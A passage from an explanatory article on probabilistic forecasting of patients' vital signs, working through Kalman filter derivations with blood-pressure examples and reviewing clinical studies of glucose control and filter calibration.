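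Ross and colleagues repaired the calibration by adding an output that predicts readiness directly. In the American data, the Brier score fell to 0.083, but the ranking became slightly worse. The new probability no longer comes from applying the criteria to forecast vital signs, so it loses some of the transparency that was the reason for forecasting them. Nobody has yet tested the system prospectively. The vital-sign criteria are also only part of the decision, since a patient with normal readings may be unable to swallow tablets or may have an infection that needs the drip.

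### Would ranges confuse or delay clinicians?

A reasonable objection is that busy doctors and nurses can act more easily on one number than on a distribution. They might ignore a wide range, or put off treatment until the next reading.

Showing clinicians a model's probabilities can improve their diagnoses, but miscalibrated probabilities are dangerous because clinicians use them. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues showed clinicians images of skin lesions, with and without a model's probabilities for each possible diagnosis. With the probabilities, the clinicians' accuracy rose from about 64% to 77%. But when the researchers altered the output to favour a wrong diagnosis, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. The study concerned diagnosis, and an interval around a future blood pressure may be harder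 to interpret than a list of possible diagnoses.

STAR largely avoids the problem, because its users don't have to interpret a range. The bedside tablet uses the percentiles to calculate the dose, feeding rate and time of the next measurement that it recommends. Staff in Liège left 98% of the full protocol's recommendations unchanged and 90% of the insulin-only version's, compared with 79% for the earlier patients, who were treated using a paper table with no forecasts. The groups were small and from different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that basing a protocol on uncertainty makes staff less willing to follow it. When nurses in Christchurch overrode STAR, typical reasons were that an insulin dose looked too high or too low, or that the time to the next measurement seemed too long. Showing them the forecast range at that moment might help them decide whether the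 worry is justified.

The delay between glucose readings is a more serious concern. STAR patients in Christchurch had about 15 readings a day. Seret, Uyttendaele and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Effective Glycaemic Control for Minimal Workload in Critically Ill Patients*, say that a Belgian trial identified this workload as a possible barrier to adoption. When they simulated 606 patients with a maximum interval of six hours instead of three, readings fell from 12.1 to 8.3 a day, but the number of patients with a hypoglycaemic event rose from 12 to 23, and the median feeding rate dropped from 100% to 85% of the goal. A forecast range can account for the longer wait and make the dose more cautious, but an unexpected fall in glucose will still go undetected until the next reading.

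## How does a Kalman filter calculate its own uncertainty?

A Kalman filter calculates its forecast ranges from two variances that its builder has to supply, the process noise $Q$ and the measurement noise $R$. One set of formulas increases the variance of the hidden state as time passes, and another reduces it when a reading arrives. STAR instead takes its ranges from the records of earlier patients.

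### The model and its two steps

A linear Gaussian state-space model has one equation for the hidden state and one for the readings:

$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + B u_t + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q)$$

$$y_t = H x_t + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, R)$$

Take the hourly mean arterial pressure of one patient, with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Blood-pressure example |
|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | Hidden state at step $t$ | True pressure |
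| $F$ | How the state carries over from one step to the next | 1 |
| $u_t$, $B$ | Known inputs, such as drug doses, and their effect on the state | None |
| $w_t$, $Q$ | Random change in the state, and its variance | $Q = 4$ mmHg² |
| $y_t$ | Reading | 66 mmHg |
| $H$ | How the state variables combine to give the reading | 1 |
| $v_t$, $R$ | Measurement error, and its variance | $R = 9$ mmHg² |

Because $F = 1$, the true pressure follows a *random walk*, in which each hour's value is the previous hour's value plus a random change. The change has a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, and the reading error has a standard deviation of 3 mmHg. The model also assumes that the changes and errors are independent of each other and from hour to hour.

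Chen, Biggie and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, set out the filter as a prediction followed by an update. Let $m_{t-1}$ and $P_{t-1}$ be the mean and variance of the state after the previous reading. The prediction moves them forward one step:

$$m_{t|t-1} = F m_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = F P_{t-1} F^\top + Q$$

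The subscript $t|t-1$ means "at step $t$, using readings up to step $t-1$". If the state has several variables, $P$ is a covariance matrix and $\top$ means transpose. With one variable, $F P F^\top$ is $F^2 P$. The patient's previous mean was 72 mmHg with a variance of 16, so the predicted mean is 72 and the predicted variance is $16 + 4 = 20$.

The update then uses the new reading:

$$e_t = y_t - H m_{t|t-1}, \qquad S_t = H P_{t|t-1} H^\top + R, \qquad K_t = P_{t|t-1} H^\top S_t^{-1}$$

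$$m_t = m_{t|t-1} + K_t e_t, \qquad P_t = P_{t|t-1} - K_t S_t K_t^\top$$

Here $e_t$ is the innovation, $S_t$ is its variance under the model, and $K_t$ is the *Kalman gain*, the fraction of the innovation used in the correction. *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (Li and Adelmann, 2022) gives the one-variable case, which needs only ordinary arithmetic. The reading of 66 gives an innovation of −6 mmHg, with a variance of $20 + 9 = 29$. The gain is $20/29 = 0.690$. The updated mean is $72 - 0.690 \times 6 = 67.9$ mmHg and the updated variance is $(1 - 0.690) \times 20 = 6.2$, a standard deviation of 2.5 mmHg.

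### The update as a weighted average

The formula for the gain follows from Bayes' rule. Before the reading, the true pressure $x$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $m = 72$ and variance $P = 20$. For any given $x$, the reading $y$ is Gaussian with mean $x$ and variance $R = 9$. Multiplying the two densities gives

$$p(x \mid y) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2P} - \frac{(y-x)^2}{2R}\right).$$

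The exponent is quadratic in $x$, so the result is Gaussian again. Collecting the terms in $x$ turns the exponent into

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R}\right)x^2 + \left(\frac{m}{P} + \frac{y}{R}\right)x + \text{constant}.$$

A Gaussian with mean $m^+$ and variance $P^+$ has the exponent $-x^2/(2P^+) + m^+x/P^+ + \text{constant}$. Matching the two expressions gives

$$\frac{1}{P^+} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R}, \qquad m^+ = \frac{m/P + y/R}{1/P + 1/R}.$$

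Statisticians call the reciprocal of a variance the *precision*. The prediction has a precision of 0.050 and the reading one of 0.111. They add up to 0.161, whose reciprocal is the updated variance, 6.2. The updated mean is an average of 72 and 66, weighted by precision. The reading's share is $0.111/0.161 = 0.690$, the same as the gain, because

$$\frac{1/R}{1/P + 1/R} = \frac{P}{P+R} = K.$$

*Data Assimilation* (2015) and *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) both write the update in terms of precisions, for any number of variables. Because precisions add, each reading reduces the variance to below both $P$ and $R$. If the process noise $Q$ were zero, the variance would keep shrinking towards zero, and new readings would eventually have almost no effect on the estimate. $Q$ prevents this by adding variance at every step.

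When the state has several variables, a reading of one can also correct the estimate of another. For example, if the prediction errors for blood pressure and heart rate tend to go in opposite directions, their covariance, an off-diagonal entry of $P_{t|t-1}$, is negative. The filter therefore lowers its estimate of blood pressure when the measured heart rate is faster than predicted.

The filter needs a starting mean and variance before the first reading. These can come from the distribution among similar patients, or the start can be *diffuse*, with a variance so large that the first estimate is practically the first reading. In *KFAS*, a guide to a software package for state-space models, Helske (2016) mentions 10 million as a typical value but warns that rounding errors can then build up, and uses an exact method instead. In the blood-pressure example, the choice soon stops affecting the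 variance. Even after a diffuse start, the variance falls to 9.0 after one reading, 5.3 after two and 4.3 after five, where it stays.

### Forecasting one and six hours ahead

To forecast further ahead, the filter repeats the prediction without an update. In the example, each hour adds $Q$ to the variance of the true pressure, and the forecast reading has the measurement error on top:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_{t+h}) = P_t + hQ, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_{t+h}) = P_t + hQ + R$$

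The mean stays at 67.9 mmHg because a random walk is equally likely to go up or down.

| Hours ahead | SD of true pressure (mmHg) | SD of reading (mmHg) | 90% interval for reading (mmHg) | Chance of reading below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 60.7 to 75.1 | 26% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 59.3 to 76.4 | 29% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 57.6 to 78.2 | 32% |

The risk rises from 26% to 32% although the predicted value doesn't move.

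The variance for the next reading is larger than the variance for the true pressure because it includes measurement noise. Madsen's notes on time series analysis give a formula for each. Someone deciding whether the organs are getting enough blood needs the interval for the true pressure. An hour ahead, that 90% interval runs from 62.6 to 73.1 mmHg, and the chance that the true pressure will be below 65 is 19%. Hospital records contain only readings, so a researcher checking coverage needs the interval for the reading. Using the interval for the true pressure instead would make a good filter look poorly calibrated, because that interval would contain only 77% of the next readings even if every number in the model were correct.

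The model can also be used to find the chance of at least one reading below 65 in the next six hours, which can't be calculated from the hourly risks alone. The simplest method is simulation. For each simulated patient, the user draws a true pressure from the updated distribution, adds six random changes in turn, and adds a measurement error to each result. The share of simulated patients with at least one reading below 65 estimates the chance. The true chance must exceed the 32% risk at hour six, because low readings at earlier hours also count.

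Long forecasts depend heavily on $F$. The variance of a random walk grows without limit, so after 24 hours without a reading the standard deviation of the true pressure would exceed 10 mmHg, and it would go on rising. A patient's pressure doesn't wander off like that. A common alternative pulls the state back towards a long-run mean $\mu$:

$$x_t - \mu = \rho\,(x_{t-1} - \mu) + w_t, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

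With $\mu = 75$, $\rho = 0.98$ and the same $Q$, the standard deviation levels off at about 10 mmHg. The long-range risk of a reading below 65 settles at about 17%, but under the random walk it climbs towards 50%. Over a few hours the two models give similar forecasts, so a short record may not show which is better.

### Missing readings and irregular gaps

*Missing Data*, a chapter of an online book, explains that when a reading is missing, the filter skips the update and keeps the predicted mean and variance. If nobody records the patient's pressure in the next hour, the mean stays at 67.9 and the variance rises from 6.2 to 10.2. When the following reading arrives, the predicted variance is 14.2. The filter gives that reading more weight because of the missed hour, with a gain of 0.61 instead of 0.49.

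If software carried the last value forward, entering the old 66 as a new reading, the variance would fall to 4.8 instead of rising to 10.2, and the mean would drop to 66.9 without any new evidence. When staff record only some vital signs, the filter updates with those. Helske's software handles this by letting the number of readings vary from step to step.

Skipping the update assumes that the absence of a reading carries no information about the patient, which is often untrue in hospitals.

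Readings at irregular times need an $F$ and a $Q$ that depend on the gap. If a random walk gains a variance of 4 per hour, then a gap of $\Delta$ hours adds $4\Delta$, so two and a half hours add 10. For the model with a long-run mean, the two quantities become

$$F_\Delta = \rho^{\Delta}, \qquad Q_\Delta = Q\,\frac{1-\rho^{2\Delta}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Uncertainty grows faster between readings when the state includes a trend. Chen and colleagues model a particle whose velocity changes at random, and the same equations could describe a blood pressure and its rate of change. The noise variance added to the position over a gap of length $\Delta$ is proportional to $\Delta^3/3$, so doubling the gap multiplies it by eight. A value of $Q$ fitted to readings five minutes apart is therefore wrong for hourly readings unless it is converted.

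In *Prediction and Imputation in Irregularly Sampled Clinical Time Series Data*, Sengupta and colleagues tested ways of including the time gap between readings in a Kalman filter, using blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate from 1,000 intensive-care patients. They removed readings at random to imitate the sparser records of ordinary wards. One model added a multiple of the gap to the state equation. Another let the gap change the transition matrix and used a second Kalman filter to model the gaps, because their length reflects how ill the patient is. Both predicted the next reading more accurately than a filter that treated the readings as evenly spaced, and the model with the second filter was the most accurate.

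These models use the time gap to improve the predicted value, but it improves their uncertainty ranges much less. In the simpler model, the predicted variance is $FPF^\top + Q$ with a constant $F$ and $Q$, so the same update applies whether the gap is a minute or several hours. In the other model, the gap affects the variance carried over from the last step but not the new variance added. Sengupta and colleagues reported only point errors, which would not reveal this problem.

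### A surprising reading does not widen the range

The variance depends on the model's settings and on when readings arrive, but not on the readings' values, which don't appear in the formulas for $P$, $S$ or $K$. Gustafsson and Hendeby point out in *Kalman Filter Properties* that a computer can calculate $P$ in advance. This was part of the filter's original appeal. Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper, *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, derives an equation for the error covariance whose solution gives the filter's coefficients without further calculation.

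If the patient's reading had been 50 instead of 66, the innovation would have been −22 mmHg, about four times its expected standard deviation of 5.4. An innovation that large should occur about four times in 100,000 readings. The patient may be bleeding, or the catheter line may be kinked, so a doctor would be much less sure of the patient's pressure than before. The filter moves its mean to 56.8 but gives it the same variance as it did after the reading of 66, 6.2. It then forecasts a 97% chance that the next reading will be below 65, which is about right if the patient is bleeding but badly wrong if the line is kinked.

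The variance also settles down. As *Filtering and Smoothing* notes, it converges to a constant when the model does not change over time. In the example, the predicted variance $p$ converges to the positive solution of $p^2 - Qp - QR = 0$:

$$p = \frac{Q + \sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR}}{2} = 8.3$$

The gain settles at 0.48. From then on, the filter moves its mean 48% of the way to each new reading, which is exponential smoothing. Its 90% interval for the next reading is always the forecast plus or minus 6.8 mmHg.

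Once readings are regular, the simplest Kalman filter, with one fixed $Q$ and $R$, gives every patient an interval of the same width, whether or not the patient is stable. A point forecast with a suitable fixed margin would do as well one step ahead. The filter still widens its interval correctly for gaps and longer horizons, and it can distinguish volatile patients from steady ones if each patient has their own $Q$. In filters for nonlinear models, the variance can also depend on the readings.

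### Where $Q$ and $R$ come from

The usual way to estimate $Q$ and $R$ is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the values that make the recorded readings most probable. The probability of a whole series is the product of the probabilities of each reading given those before it. The filter already calculates these as Gaussians centred on the forecast with variance $S_t$. For $n$ readings of one variable,

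$$\log L(Q,R) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log 2\pi + \log S_t + \frac{e_t^2}{S_t}\right).$$

This is the *prediction-error decomposition*. It equals the total log-likelihood of the filter's one-step forecasts, so fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the $Q$ and $R$ that give the lowest total negative log-likelihood (NLL). The $\log S_t$ term penalises ranges that are too wide, and the $e_t^2/S_t$ term penalises ranges that are too narrow. For a constant $S$ and a given set of innovations, the two balance when $S$ equals the mean squared innovation.

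But $S$ contains both kinds of noise, so the size of the innovations cannot separate them. The information that does so is in the order of the readings. A real change in pressure persists, while a measurement error usually disappears at the next reading. In the random-walk model, the change between consecutive readings is $y_t - y_{t-1} = w_t + v_t - v_{t-1}$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_t - y_{t-1}) = Q + 2R, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(y_t - y_{t-1},\; y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) = -R.$$

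With $Q = 4$ and $R = 9$, each change has a variance of 22 and a covariance of −9 with the previous change. The covariance gives $R = 9$, and subtracting $2R$ from the variance gives $Q = 22 - 18 = 4$.

*Expectation-maximisation* reaches the maximum-likelihood values by another route. Shumway and Stoffer (1982), in *An Approach to Time Series Smoothing and Forecasting Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for state-space models with missing observations. It starts from a guess at $Q$ and $R$ and alternates two steps. The first runs a Kalman *smoother*, which estimates each past state from the whole record, including later readings. The second sets $R$ to the average expected squared error of a reading, and $Q$ to the average expected squared random change in the state:

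$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[(y_t - m_{t|n})^2 + P_{t|n}\Big]$$

Here $m_{t|n}$ and $P_{t|n}$ are the smoothed mean and variance, and the sum covers only steps with a reading. Leaving out $P_{t|n}$ would treat the smoothed states as exact and make $R$ too small. Sengupta and colleagues used this method and fitted one set of parameters to all their training patients, so their filters had no separate $Q$ for volatile patients.

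Kalman developed the filter for models with known parameters, and estimating the parameters from the data can make the filter's state estimates much less accurate. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated series of 100 readings from a one-variable model with a long-run mean, at seven levels of process noise. They then estimated the true states twice, once with the correct parameters and once with parameters fitted to the series. In 29.6% of simulations, the error in the states was at least 50% larger with the fitted parameters. The problem was worst when measurement error was large compared with real change, which is when a filter is most needed. The fitted measurement error was often near zero, so the estimated states followed the noisy readings. Using series of 500 readings reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The problem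 was also milder for a random walk.

Auger-Méthé and colleagues then fixed the measurement noise at its true value, and the share of simulations with the larger error fell to 5.0%. For blood pressure, this suggests measuring the instrument's error separately and estimating only $Q$ from the patient's record. Chen and colleagues warn that laboratory tests may not show how a sensor behaves in use. A bench test of a pressure sensor would not include the bubbles and clots that form in a patient's line. Helske notes that the likelihood often has several peaks, so the fit can depend on the starting guess, and recommends trying several starting guesses.

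### Testing the innovations

The innovations make it possible to test the fitted filter without knowing the true pressure. If the model is right, the standardised innovations $e_t/\sqrt{S_t}$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated over time. The patient's reading of 66 gives a standardised innovation of $-6/5.4 = -1.1$, which is unremarkable.

Engineers often average the squares of these values, a statistic called the *normalised innovation squared*. The average should be close to 1 for one measured variable and close to $k$ for $k$ variables. A higher average means the filter's calculated variances are too small, and a lower average means they are too large. With 100 readings of one variable, a correct filter's average falls between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time. An average of 1.5 would mean the innovations have 50% more variance than the filter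 calculates, and its 90% intervals would cover only about 82% of readings.

Chen and colleagues usually average over many simulated runs. A hospital has only one record per patient, so it must average over time instead. *Weak in the NEES?*, a 2018 paper on tuning, notes that tests on real sensor data depend on the innovations being *ergodic*, meaning that an average over time can stand in for an average over many runs. If a patient is stable for a day and then unstable for an hour, the filter can pass the test overall even though its ranges were too wide during the stable day and too narrow during the unstable hour.

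A filter can pass the average test with the wrong $Q$ and $R$. Suppose the true values for a series of blood-pressure readings are $R = 9$ and $Q = 4$, but the filter uses $R = 0$ and $Q = 22$. Setting $R = 0$ treats the readings as exact, so the filter always forecasts the last reading. Its innovations are the changes between consecutive readings. Their true variance is 22, the same as the filter calculates, so the average is 1 and the one-step intervals have the right coverage. But six hours ahead, the filter calculates a standard deviation of 11.5 mmHg when the standard deviation of its errors is only 6.5 mmHg, so its 90% interval covers 99.6% of readings.

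Two further checks would reveal the problem with this filter. Helske also examines the autocorrelation of the residuals, because successive innovations should be uncorrelated, and this filter's have a correlation of −0.41. Chen and colleagues compare forecasts over several time intervals, since wrong noise values that look right over one interval may look wrong over another. This still left some ambiguity in their tests, so they check the spread of the normalised innovations as well as their average.

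### What the theory guarantees

The Kalman filter gives the exact distribution of the hidden state, given all the readings so far, if the following conditions hold:

- The state and the readings follow the linear equations, with the correct $F$, $B$ and $H$.
- The noise is Gaussian and independent, with the correct $Q$ and $R$.
- The starting distribution is Gaussian and correct.

The forecast distributions are then exact too, so 90% intervals contain 90% of readings. This holds even within a subset of forecasts selected using only readings made before each forecast. It may not hold for a subset chosen with knowledge the filter lacks, such as which patients are about to bleed.

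Part of the guarantee still holds if the noise is not Gaussian but has mean zero, no correlation over time and the stated variances. Gustafsson and Hendeby describe the filter as the best linear unbiased estimator, meaning that no other unbiased method that combines the readings linearly has a smaller error variance. $P$ is still the variance of the filter's errors, but probabilities calculated from it by assuming a Gaussian distribution may be wrong. For example, a measurement variance of about 9 could come from an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 2 mmHg for 49 readings in 50 and 16 mmHg for the other. Gaussian intervals would then be wider than necessary for most readings, and extreme errors would be far more common than those intervals imply.

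The guarantee also assumes that the parameters are known. Helske notes that the filter's results match a full Bayesian analysis given all the parameters. In practice, users enter their estimates of $Q$ and $R$ as if they were certain, which leaves out the epistemic uncertainty about them. Suppose a short record fits $Q = 1$ and $Q = 9$ about equally well. For the patient with the reading of 66, the six-hour forecast has a standard deviation of 4.6 mmHg if $Q = 1$ and 8.3 mmHg if $Q = 9$, and the risk of a reading below 65 is 25% or 38% respectively. A filter that uses $Q = 4$ gives a risk of 32%, with no indication that this figure is uncertain.

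A Bayesian analysis can include this uncertainty by averaging the forecasts over all plausible values of $Q$ and $R$. Auger-Méthé and colleagues suggest a *parametric bootstrap*, in which the user simulates many series from the fitted model, refits the model to each and sees how much the estimates vary. They expect the resulting intervals to be wide because the estimates in their simulations varied so much.

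## How are Kalman-style models fitted to real patients?

The ordinary Kalman filter is exact only for linear equations, and few models of the body are linear. In a glucose model, for example, the effect of insulin depends on how much glucose is in the blood. The patient's parameters are also unknown, so the filter has to estimate them from the same few readings it uses to track the patient. The equations can come from physiology, as in the glucose studies below, or from a trained neural network.

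### Four filters for nonlinear models

When a nonlinear equation moves a Gaussian distribution forward in time, the result is no longer Gaussian. Four common filters handle this in different ways.

| Filter | How it moves the distribution forward | What it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Extended | Runs the model once from the mean, and uses the model's slope there to update the covariance | Treats the model as a straight line near the mean |
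| Unscented | Runs the model from a few chosen points and takes their weighted mean and covariance | Treats the result as Gaussian |
| Ensemble | Runs the model from a random sample of states, often tens or hundreds | Estimates the covariance from a small sample and corrects every member linearly |
| Particle | Runs the model from a large random sample and reweights it after each reading | Uses a finite sample, which may have to be enormous if the state has many variables |

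In the earlier chemotherapy example, the patient's lowest neutrophil count is $2.0\,e^{-\theta}$, and the sensitivity $\theta$ has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The exact distribution of the count has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The extended filter underestimates both. It runs the model at $\theta = 1.2$, which gives a mean of 0.60. The slope there is −0.60, so its estimate of the standard deviation is $0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.30$.

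Biswas, Sutradhar and Datta (2018), in *Estimation of parameters for plasma glucose regulation in type‐2 diabetics*, set out how the unscented filter chooses its points. For $n$ variables with mean $m$ and covariance $P$, there are $2n+1$ of them:

$$\xi_0 = m, \qquad \xi_i = m \pm \left(\sqrt{(n+\kappa)P}\right)_i, \qquad W_0 = \frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{2(n+\kappa)}$$

The usual choice is $\kappa = 3-n$. In the chemotherapy example $n = 1$, and the filter works as follows:

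1. It places points at $\theta$ = 1.20, 2.07 and 0.33, with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.
2. It runs the model from each point, which gives counts of 0.60, 0.25 and 1.43.
3. It takes their weighted mean, 0.68, and standard deviation, 0.36. Both are almost exactly right.
4. When a blood test arrives, it calculates the gain from the way $\theta$ and the count vary together across the points.

With $y_i$ for the count from point $i$ and $\hat y$ for their weighted mean, the last step is

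$$S = \sum_i W_i (y_i-\hat y)^2 + R, \qquad C = \sum_i W_i(\xi_i - m)(y_i - \hat y), \qquad K = \frac{C}{S}.$$

Suppose the measured count is 0.40, with an error standard deviation of 0.1. Then $C = -0.17$ and $K = -1.23$, so the estimate of the sensitivity $\theta$, which nobody can measure directly, rises from 1.20 to 1.55 and its standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

An accurate mean and standard deviation do not guarantee an accurate risk. Before the blood test, a Gaussian with the unscented filter's mean and standard deviation gives a 31% chance of a count below 0.5, when the true chance is 35%. Its 90% interval is 0.09 to 1.27, while the true interval is 0.26 to 1.37. The extended filter's 37% is closer to the true chance only because its errors partly cancel. Forecasting the logarithm of the count would solve the problem here, because the logarithm is linear in $\theta$, but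 a model with many variables rarely has such a transformation.

An ensemble filter with 50 members would typically miss the mean by about 0.05 through sampling error alone. When a reading arrives, the filter moves each member by the gain times that member's innovation. It compares each member with a slightly different copy of the reading, made by adding random measurement error, because otherwise the ensemble would become too narrow. A particle filter leaves its particles where they are and changes their weights. After the reading of 0.40, a particle that had forecast 0.60 has 14% of the weight of one that had forecast 0.40.

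Biswas and colleagues applied the unscented filter to a glucose model with 12 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. Using only blood glucose readings, the filter tracked all the hidden variables closely over 24 simulated hours. But the simulation used the same equations as the filter, and real patients do not follow those equations. With 12 variables, the usual $\kappa$ also gives the central point a weight of −3, and negative weights can produce a negative variance, which is impossible.

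### Glucose forecasts from finger-prick readings

In *Personalized glucose forecasting for type 2 diabetes using data assimilation*, Albers, Levine and colleagues (2017) used records that people could keep at home to forecast how much a meal would raise their glucose. Five people, three of whom had type 2 diabetes, recorded their meals and measured their glucose with finger pricks. Nutritionists estimated the carbohydrate in each meal.

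Albers and colleagues tried two physiological models. The "ultradian" model, named after glucose swings that last a few hours, has six state variables and 30 parameters. The "meal" model describes digestion in more detail and has 12 state variables and 70 parameters. The team estimated only three parameters in each model and left the others at standard values.

They used a dual unscented filter, in which one filter estimates the current state, such as glucose and insulin, and the other estimates the parameters. A "forgetting factor" inflates the parameters' covariance by a fixed proportion at each step, so the model can keep adapting if the person changes. The filter also replaces negative points with small positive values, because a negative amount of insulin is impossible. Albers and colleagues call these corrections ad hoc and warn that they can make the parameters settle too early.

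The parameters took about 50 readings to settle, or roughly a week for someone measuring eight times a day. The table gives root mean squared errors in mg/dL (18 mg/dL is 1 mmol/L). "No learning" means running the ultradian model from the latest reading with standard parameters. The Gaussian process is a statistical method that forecasts from the outcomes of similar past meals.

| Person | Readings | Standard deviation of own readings | Ultradian, no learning | Ultradian, dual filter | Meal model, dual filter | Gaussian process |
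|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (diabetes) | 304 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 25 |
| 2 (diabetes) | 211 | 32 | 42 | 31 | 36 | 35 |
| 3 (diabetes) | 24 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 53 | Too few meals |
| 4 | 520 | 17 | 25 | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| 5 | 322 | 16 | 22 | 17 | 24 | 19 |

Learning the parameters clearly helped, and the simpler model did better for every person. But the best filter's errors were almost the same as the standard deviation of each person's readings, which is the error from forecasting that person's average every time. Finding that average quickly is an achievement, because it is known only in hindsight. Still, the correlations between the filter's forecasts and the readings were low, at 0.10 to 0.38, so it seems to have learned each person's usual level much better than the effect of individual meals.

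The Gaussian process needed 50 meals for training and forecast only readings taken after meals, so its errors are not strictly comparable with the filter's. The main advantage of starting from physiology is that the filter can make forecasts from little data. It could make them for person 3, who had just 24 readings.

Albers and colleagues also compared the filter with two certified diabetes educators. The educators studied five days of each person's records, then predicted glucose after meals from another five days. Each comparison covered 14 meals.

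| Typical error (mg/dL) | Ultradian | Meal model | Educator 1 | Educator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, one hour after eating | 49 | 44 | 29 | 26 |
| Person 1, two hours after eating | 23 | 17 | 30 | 30 |
| Person 2, two hours after eating | 24 | 32 | 22 | 18 |

Both educators had smaller errors than both models in two of the three comparisons, although Albers and colleagues conclude that the filter's forecasts are at least as accurate as the educators'. Fourteen meals are too few to rank the filter against the educators, but it may still be useful because few people can ask an educator about every meal.

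The study shows much less about uncertainty. An unscented filter calculates a covariance for every forecast, but Albers and colleagues did not report how often readings fell within intervals based on it. Instead, they tested ranges based on the forecast curve from 30 to 120 minutes after a meal. The curve's standard deviation over that period, about 15 mg/dL either way, gave a range containing about 40% of readings. The distance between its highest and lowest points gave a range of 15 to 20 mg/dL either way, which contained 50 to 60%. These ranges measure how much glucose is forecast to change, which can be large even when the forecast is certain, or small when it is uncertain. The ranges have no stated probability of containing a reading, so it is unclear whether 40% is too low.

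Another test compared the distribution of all the forecasts with that of all the readings. Shuffling the forecasts among the meals would not change the result, so the test does not establish that the forecasts are calibrated.

### Too many parameters for too few readings

A parameter is *identifiable* if its value can be determined from the data. Many parameters in physiological models are not. Suppose glucose falls at a rate of $S_I \times I$, where $S_I$ is insulin sensitivity and $I$ is the insulin level, and nobody measures insulin. A patient with a sensitivity of 0.02 and an insulin level of 10 has the same rate, 0.2, as a patient with a sensitivity of 0.01 and a level of 20, so the two can't be distinguished from glucose readings alone.

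The difference matters when someone changes the treatment. If an infusion raises the insulin level by 10, the rate becomes 0.4 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. A model can therefore forecast well under the current treatment and still mispredict the effect of a different dose.

One remedy is to fix most of the parameters, as Albers and colleagues did in 2017. STAR goes further and estimates only insulin sensitivity. Fixing parameters makes it possible to fit the model to a handful of readings, but the filter's variance leaves out any uncertainty about the fixed parameters. Knapp, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing computational models to construct medical digital twins*, instead give the unknown parameters a starting distribution from a reference population and use an ensemble filter to narrow it. If the readings carry no information about a parameter, its distribution should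 stay wide. They tested the method only on simulated systems.

In *Interpretable Forecasting of Physiology in the ICU Using Constrained Data Assimilation* (2023), Albers, Sirlanci and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble filter could fail badly on hospital records. They used the ultradian model to forecast glucose in nine patients from a neurological intensive care unit in New York. The records included glucose, insulin doses and feeding, but not blood insulin. The filter had 50 ensemble members and estimated either eight parameters or five of those eight. Albers and colleagues wanted accurate forecasts within a day of admission, so the filter had to learn from fewer than 24 readings.

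With eight parameters, typical errors after the first day ranged from 18 mg/dL for the best patient to 98 mg/dL for the worst. For one patient, the filter's insulin estimate drifted to implausible levels, and it forecast glucose close to zero. The filter took four and a half days to recover.

Albers and colleagues then added limits to the filter. An ensemble update can be written as a search for the state $v$ that best balances the reading against the member's forecast $\hat v$. If $\hat C$ is the ensemble covariance, it minimises

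$$\tfrac12\,(y-Hv)^\top R^{-1}(y-Hv) + \tfrac12\,(v-\hat v)^\top \hat C^{-1}(v-\hat v).$$

The constrained filter minimises the same expression, but only over states within set bounds, such as an insulin level between 75 and 275. For the patient with the near-zero forecasts, the constraint cut the recovery time to between 1 and 1.5 days and the typical error from about 71 to 32 mg/dL. Across the nine patients, the insulin limits reduced the mean squared error by at least 40% for three and by less for two, and made no real difference for the other four.

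The benefit depended on which quantity was limited and how tightly. Tighter limits on insulin made forecasts worse for four patients. Limits on glucose, which the staff already measured, did not help. When the model had only five parameters to adjust, even the successful insulin limits made forecasts worse for about a third of patients, because the model had too little flexibility left to fit those patients.

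The constrained filter had lower error, but it introduced a new problem by often settling on parameters that produced an almost flat glucose curve, even though patients on continuous tube feeding have regular swings in glucose. A flat curve can have a lower mean squared error than one with realistic swings. Suppose glucose swings 20 mg/dL above and below its mean, and the readings are too sparse to show when the peaks occur. A forecast with the right swings at random times has a mean squared error of 400, whereas a flat line at the mean has an error of 200.

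A flat curve is physiologically wrong and can also make the ranges too narrow. Albers and colleagues often saw their filters underestimate the variation in glucose, and they suspect flat curves are the cause. They judged the ensemble's spread by eye and did not calculate coverage, so the size of the problem is unknown. They conjecture that below some measurement frequency, a simple linear model will beat any detailed nonlinear one.

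### Separating artefacts from illness

An ordinary Kalman filter responds to a sudden reading of 50 mmHg in the same way whether the patient is bleeding or the catheter line is kinked. A *switching model* runs a Kalman filter for each explanation and calculates how probable each explanation is. A hidden setting $s$ selects the matrices of the filter, including $Q$ and $R$. After a reading, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each setting:

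$$p(s \mid y) \propto p(s)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{S_s}}\exp\left(-\frac{e_s^2}{2S_s}\right)$$

Here $e_s$ and $S_s$ are the innovation and its variance under that setting. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the filter forecast 72 mmHg. Suppose a kinked line raises the measurement noise $R$ from 9 to 900, while bleeding raises the process noise $Q$ from 4 to 400.

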